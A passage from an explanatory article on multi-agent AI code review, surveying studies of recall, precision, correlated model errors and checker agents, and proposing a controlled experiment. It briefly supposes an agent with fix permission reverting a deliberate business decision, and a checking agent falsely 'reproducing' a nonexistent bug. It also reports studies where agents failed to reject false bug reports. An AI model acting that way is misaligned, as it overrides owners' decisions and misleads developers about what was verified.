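This matters for ultrareview because each finding comes with an explanation, and the developer can ask Claude to fix the problem in the same session. A cautious developer would ask for one fix at a time, read the resulting diff and rerun the tests. A later ultrareview could also catch the damage but would cost another $5 to $25.

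### Whether people still need to understand the code

A second purpose of code review, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is to help programmers learn how the whole system works by reading each other's changes. As agents take over the reading, people learn less this way. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase.

In a July 2026 essay that Willison quotes, the programmer Armin Ronacher argued that this loss is serious. A programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code used to have to read it, ask questions and perhaps talk to another team. Much of that time was wasted, but Ronacher wrote that "this friction synchronizes people", because some of it was how the two programmers found out whether they still agreed about how the system worked.

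Willison, who also writes software, puts more weight on verification. A developer must be able to give an agent clear instructions and then confirm that it followed them. That sometimes means reading every line, but Willison thinks reading has never been the most effective way to check a change.

In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) tells most developers to stop reading code altogether, except code whose failure would endanger lives or critical infrastructure. Bronsdon's agents write the code and produce evidence that it works, another model checks that evidence, and Bronsdon handles only exceptions and questions of judgement. The method also includes a review by a second family of models.

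The disagreement is partly about what a reviewer needs to know. Suppose the shop decides to accept orders for bolts it doesn't have yet, so it deletes its stock check. A stock of −95 then means the shop owes customers 95 bolts. An agent could reproduce the negative number and still be wrong to call it a bug. Someone has to know about the decision or have written it down where the agent will read it.

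Ronacher thinks teams rarely write this kind of knowledge down in one place. Bronsdon's method depends on people doing so, because it starts with a person defining the task and its limits. If the shop's owner forgets to mention the new policy, every reviewer may agree that deleting the check was a mistake, and an agent with permission to fix it could put the check back.

How much this matters depends on the project. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani contrasts a side project that a dozen people will ever run with a ten-year-old business system that a team has to maintain. The side project's author probably remembers every decision in it, but the people who made the decisions in the older system may have left years ago, and the code may be the only record of them.

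## What controlled studies show about using several reviewers

There seems to be no published controlled test of ultrareview. Anthropic hasn't released its prompts, models or fleet size, so outsiders can't rebuild it to test it themselves. But researchers have tested parts of the design, such as reviewing a change several times, checking the findings and dividing work between agents. Several reviews usually find more bugs than one, though far fewer than you'd expect if the reviews were independent, and a better prompt sometimes improves results as much for less money.

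### Why five reviewers may miss fewer bugs than one

If each reviewer misses half the bugs in a change, independently of the others, five reviewers together would miss only about 3% of them (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

Copies of one model are unlikely to be that independent. Suppose instead that 40% of the bugs are invisible to every copy, and that each copy misses any other bug one time in six. A single reviewer still misses half:

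0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5

Five reviewers still miss about 40%:

0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)⁵ ≈ 0.4

| Reviewers | Bugs all miss, if misses are independent | Bugs all miss, if 40% are invisible |
| - | - | - |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 5 | 3% | 40% |

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that one reviewer's miss rate isn't enough to predict how much a second reviewer will help. In the last column, the second reviewer provides most of the gain, and extra copies can never bring the miss rate below 40%.

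### What repeated reviews find

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a GPT-5.6 model review short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Of these, 110 passed the tests the reviewer could see but failed hidden ones, and 150 passed both.

One reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty functions, and eight readings together flagged 30.0%. If the misses had been independent, eight readings would have flagged about 60% (1 − 0.893⁸). The eighth reading still added about two percentage points, so the detection rate had not yet leveled off.

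The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. The 20 readings Dong pooled from three groups of reviewers flagged 48.2% of the faulty functions and 36.0% of the correct ones.

Those 20 readings all missed 57 faulty functions. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of them, the written specification didn't settle what the hidden tests required. Adding reviewers wouldn't help in those cases, because the missing requirements weren't written down.

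Ultrareview's recall is probably higher than Dong's figures, because its agents can read a whole repository and run the code. The bugs in Dong's study were also unusually hard to find, since one set of tests had already missed them all.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated reviews on 1,000 real pull requests from 12 Python projects. A review tool ran up to ten times on each pull request, and a model merged the reports. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten reviews raised recall from 13.9% to 30.4%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 15.3% to 21.9%, which implies that precision stayed at about 17%.

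Merging therefore doubled the number of real problems found without making the list less reliable, but the list was already unreliable, with about five in six comments matching nothing in the benchmark's record of what needed changing. The gains tailed off after five reviews, while the cost kept rising in proportion to the number of reviews. The scores are out of date because the models date from 2025, but other models may well show the same shrinking gains.

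Without a good filter, extra reviewers can make the results almost useless. *MultiVer* (2026) describes a team of specialised agents that looked for security flaws in 202 Python samples, about half of which were safe. The security specialist alone caught 65.7% of the flaws. The full team caught 82.7% but also flagged 85% of the safe samples, so about half its warnings were wrong, as they would have been if it had flagged every sample.

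### Several agents on real pull requests

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of ultrareview's design. It uses 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source repositories, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the rest were found later.

Each agent worked in a sandbox with a copy of the repository. It didn't know that the change contained a bug, and it ranked its findings by severity. The researchers counted how often the bug was among the top five findings. They tried several set-ups with GPT-5.6 Sol:

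| Set-up | Caught, of bugs found before the merge | Caught, of bugs found after the merge | Average cost per review |
| - | - | - | - |
| One agent | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| One agent with a prompt asking for comprehensive findings | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |
| One agent, then another to improve its review | 67.1% | 52.0% | $3.62 |
| Three reviews, merged | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Five reviews, merged | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
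| Three reviews by different models, merged | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| A lead agent with subagents | 61.9% | 55.0% | $6.44 |

Five merged reviews caught 4.7 percentage points more of the bugs than one review, averaged over the two groups, but cost about 5.5 times as much. The comprehensive prompt produced a slightly larger gain and cost less than the ordinary review. The default prompt told the agent to report only important findings, so the agent may have held back real bugs.

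The prompt made little difference to Claude Opus 5, which already listed about six findings per review. On its own, Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, more than any of the GPT-5.6 Sol set-ups, for $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6 had caught 47.7% five months earlier. In this test, changing the model helped more than adding agents.

Yang and colleagues didn't merge several Opus 5 reviews, so we don't know how much several Claude reviewers would gain over one. They did test Opus 5 with Claude Code's own review command, which started an average of nine subagents per run and cost much more. Claude models generally did better in GitHub's Copilot CLI than in Claude Code. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so an independent repeat of that comparison would be useful.

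The study has two gaps that matter for ultrareview. It measured recall but not precision, so it can't show how many false alarms each set-up produced. None of the set-ups required agents to reproduce a bug, and agents ran code in only about 8% of their turns.

The agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so they had usually read the right file when they missed the bug. This casts doubt on the idea that more agents help by covering more code.

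Scores like these depend heavily on the benchmark, so comparing set-ups on one benchmark is more useful than any single score. In November, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) reported in *CR-Bench-v2* that even the strongest review agents found only about a third of known defects. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), from March, tools including Claude Code found about 40% of the issues, though newer models probably find more.

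### Errors that reviewers share

One of Yang and colleagues' tasks came from Selenium, a tool for testing websites. The pull request's description and a comment in the code both wrongly said that a condition was correct, and every model approved it. More reviewers reading the same comment might well have made the same mistake.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Missing the same bug isn't quite the same as choosing the same wrong answer, but if this pattern also holds for code review, combining several models' reviews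 may help less as models improve.

Shared errors also weaken votes, such as those the Claude Code team's verifiers take on each finding. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences related to each other, then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is:

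9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, a panel of any size could be worth at most about 2.6 votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Judging sentences is very different from judging bugs, so the correlation may differ for code. It could be higher for a panel of only Claude agents.

Paddo's logs couldn't show whether another company's model helps more than a second Claude review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, made that comparison with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had generated:

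- Two separate Claude reviews found 42.7% of the errors.
- One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7%.

However, two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the small gap could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer of this material, although Claude had the higher F1 score on code alone. Song also had no raw output for the Claude reviews, so nobody can fully check those records.

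Yang and colleagues found that three reviews by different models caught slightly fewer bugs than three by GPT-5.6 Sol. The case for adding another company's model is therefore weaker than it looks from paddo's logs.

Human reviewers seem to add more. In Yang and colleagues' data, Opus 5 and the original human reviewers together caught 82.1% of the bugs, about ten percentage points more than Opus 5 alone. This comparison favours people, though, because the benchmark contains only bugs that people eventually found.

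### What a checker removes

Suppose reviewers report 20 suspected bugs, of which 8 are real, so precision is 40%. A checker then keeps 90% of the real bugs and rejects 80% of the false ones. On average, these remain:

Real bugs: 8 × 0.9 = 7.2

False alarms: 12 × 0.2 = 2.4

Precision: 7.2 / (7.2 + 2.4) = 75%

Precision has nearly doubled, but a tenth of the real bugs are no longer reported. Over ten such changes, the developer would avoid 96 false alarms and miss eight real bugs, which may be acceptable for an internal tool but not for a payment system.

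This example is also hypothetical, and its checker is much better than some real ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that models checking other models' output accepted more than 96% of valid answers but typically rejected less than 25% of invalid ones. A checker with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would raise the example's precision from 40% to only 46%.

Agents can also make mistakes when they have to reproduce a bug, though this should be a stricter check. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents received 192 true and false bug reports and had to either write a test that demonstrated each bug or say that this was impossible. Claude Code, with no special set-up, failed to reject 96% of the false reports, and OpenAI's Codex failed to reject 85%.

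In the inventory program, a careless checking agent could "reproduce" the false bug with the order for −10 bolts:

```
conn = make_test_database({"bolt": 5})
take_stock(conn, "bolt", -10)
print(read_quantity(conn, "bolt"))    # prints 15
```

The stock does rise to 15, but no customer could cause this because the order form rejects negative numbers. A good checker would have to place the order through the form. Anthropic hasn't said how ultrareview prevents mistakes like this.

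Checking can work well when the agents have something reliable to check against, such as an official specification. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in mobile-phone network software. The searching agent produced 62 false alarms. A second agent compared each finding with the specification, which cut the false alarms to 19, and a third tried to trigger each flaw, which cut them to 12. Precision rose from 37% to 65% and then 75%, and the system still found the same 15 of the 22 known flaws.

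In the same experiment, the third agent was given all 22 known flaws and triggered 19 of them. A model with only a simple prompt triggered 8. A reviewer that dropped every finding it couldn't reproduce would therefore lose 3 of the 22 real flaws with the better agent and 14 with the simple prompt. Ultrareview's recall may depend as much on the agents that check findings as on the agents that search for them.

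A test can correct errors that a vote would miss. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. One practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

### Several agents or one with the same budget

Five agents use roughly five times as much computing as one, so a fair comparison should let the single agent use just as much. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, the agents beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of those, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the results.

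One of the nine studies covered 14 pairings of models and benchmarks. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote over five answers was right 74.7% of the time, and five agents that debated each other were right 71.5% of the time. Debate therefore did better than a single answer but lost some of the gain from voting.

From what Anthropic has published, ultrareview's parallel reviewers seem to work more like agents answering separately than agents debating, so the results for debating agents are weak evidence against it. Voting also works differently for bugs than for questions with one right answer. If only one reviewer in five spots a real bug, a majority vote discards it, while a good checker could confirm it.

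*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five multi-agent designs at equal budgets of thinking tokens. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, the single agent did as well or better at every budget except the smallest.

Their explanation is that agents working together pass on messages, and a message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from. This argument depends on a single agent making full use of everything it reads. An agent reviewing 8,000 changed lines may not, so parallel reviewers could have an advantage on very large changes.

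Whether several agents do better than one also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and design, with the same limit on total steps whether one agent or several did the work. The multi-agent results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on planning in Minecraft. The financial work was easy to split into separate searches, whereas each Minecraft step depended on the one before.

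The multi-agent designs did 2% to 15% worse at fixing software problems, but each test used only 20 problems. Reviewing may suit several agents better than fixing does, because two reviewers can look for bugs in different files without waiting for each other.

Cooperation can also help when a program can reliably score the result. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. Code review only partly meets this condition, because a test can confirm that a bug is real, but no program can determine whether a review has found every bug.

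### An experiment to separate the causes

If ultrareview finds more bugs than a local review, the reason could be more agents, more compute, better checking or running in the cloud. A controlled experiment could change these one at a time. It would need several hundred recent pull requests, some with bugs that people have since confirmed and some with no known bugs. Every set-up would use the same Claude model and merge duplicate findings in the same way.

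Let one unit of budget be the number of tokens that an ordinary review uses:

| Set-up | Search | Checking | Total budget | Location |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| A | One reviewer with 1 unit | None | 1 unit | Laptop |
| B | One reviewer with 6 units | None | 6 units | Laptop |
| C | Six reviewers with 1 unit each | None | 6 units | Laptop |
| D | Four reviewers with 1 unit each | 2 units for reproducing findings | 6 units | Laptop |
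| E | Four reviewers with 1 unit each | 2 units for reproducing findings | 6 units | Cloud |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of more computing, and comparing B with C would show the effect of dividing that computing between agents. Comparing C with D would show whether a third of the budget is better used for checking than for two more reviewers. The researchers could measure the effect of checking alone by comparing D's findings before and after that stage.

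D and E should find about the same bugs if both machines have the same software, memory and network access. A large difference would suggest that something about the cloud machine, such as tests timing out, affects the agents' work.

Since no list of known bugs is complete, people would have to judge whether each finding is real, without knowing which set-up produced it. The researchers should run every set-up several times, because the same agents can report different bugs in the same code from one run to the next. They would also need a large sample, because with 100 bugs, the 4.7-point gain that Yang and colleagues measured would be about five bugs, which could easily be chance.

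Only Anthropic could run this experiment with ultrareview's own agents, because users can't choose the number of reviewers or turn off the checking. Outsiders could still test the product as a whole by running ultrareview once on each change, spending the same amount on repeated local reviews with `/code-review high`, and comparing ultrareview's findings with the pooled findings from the local reviews. For 200 changes, ultrareview would typically cost $1,000 to $5,000, and the local reviews would cost the same. The results would show which option finds more bugs for the money, but not why.
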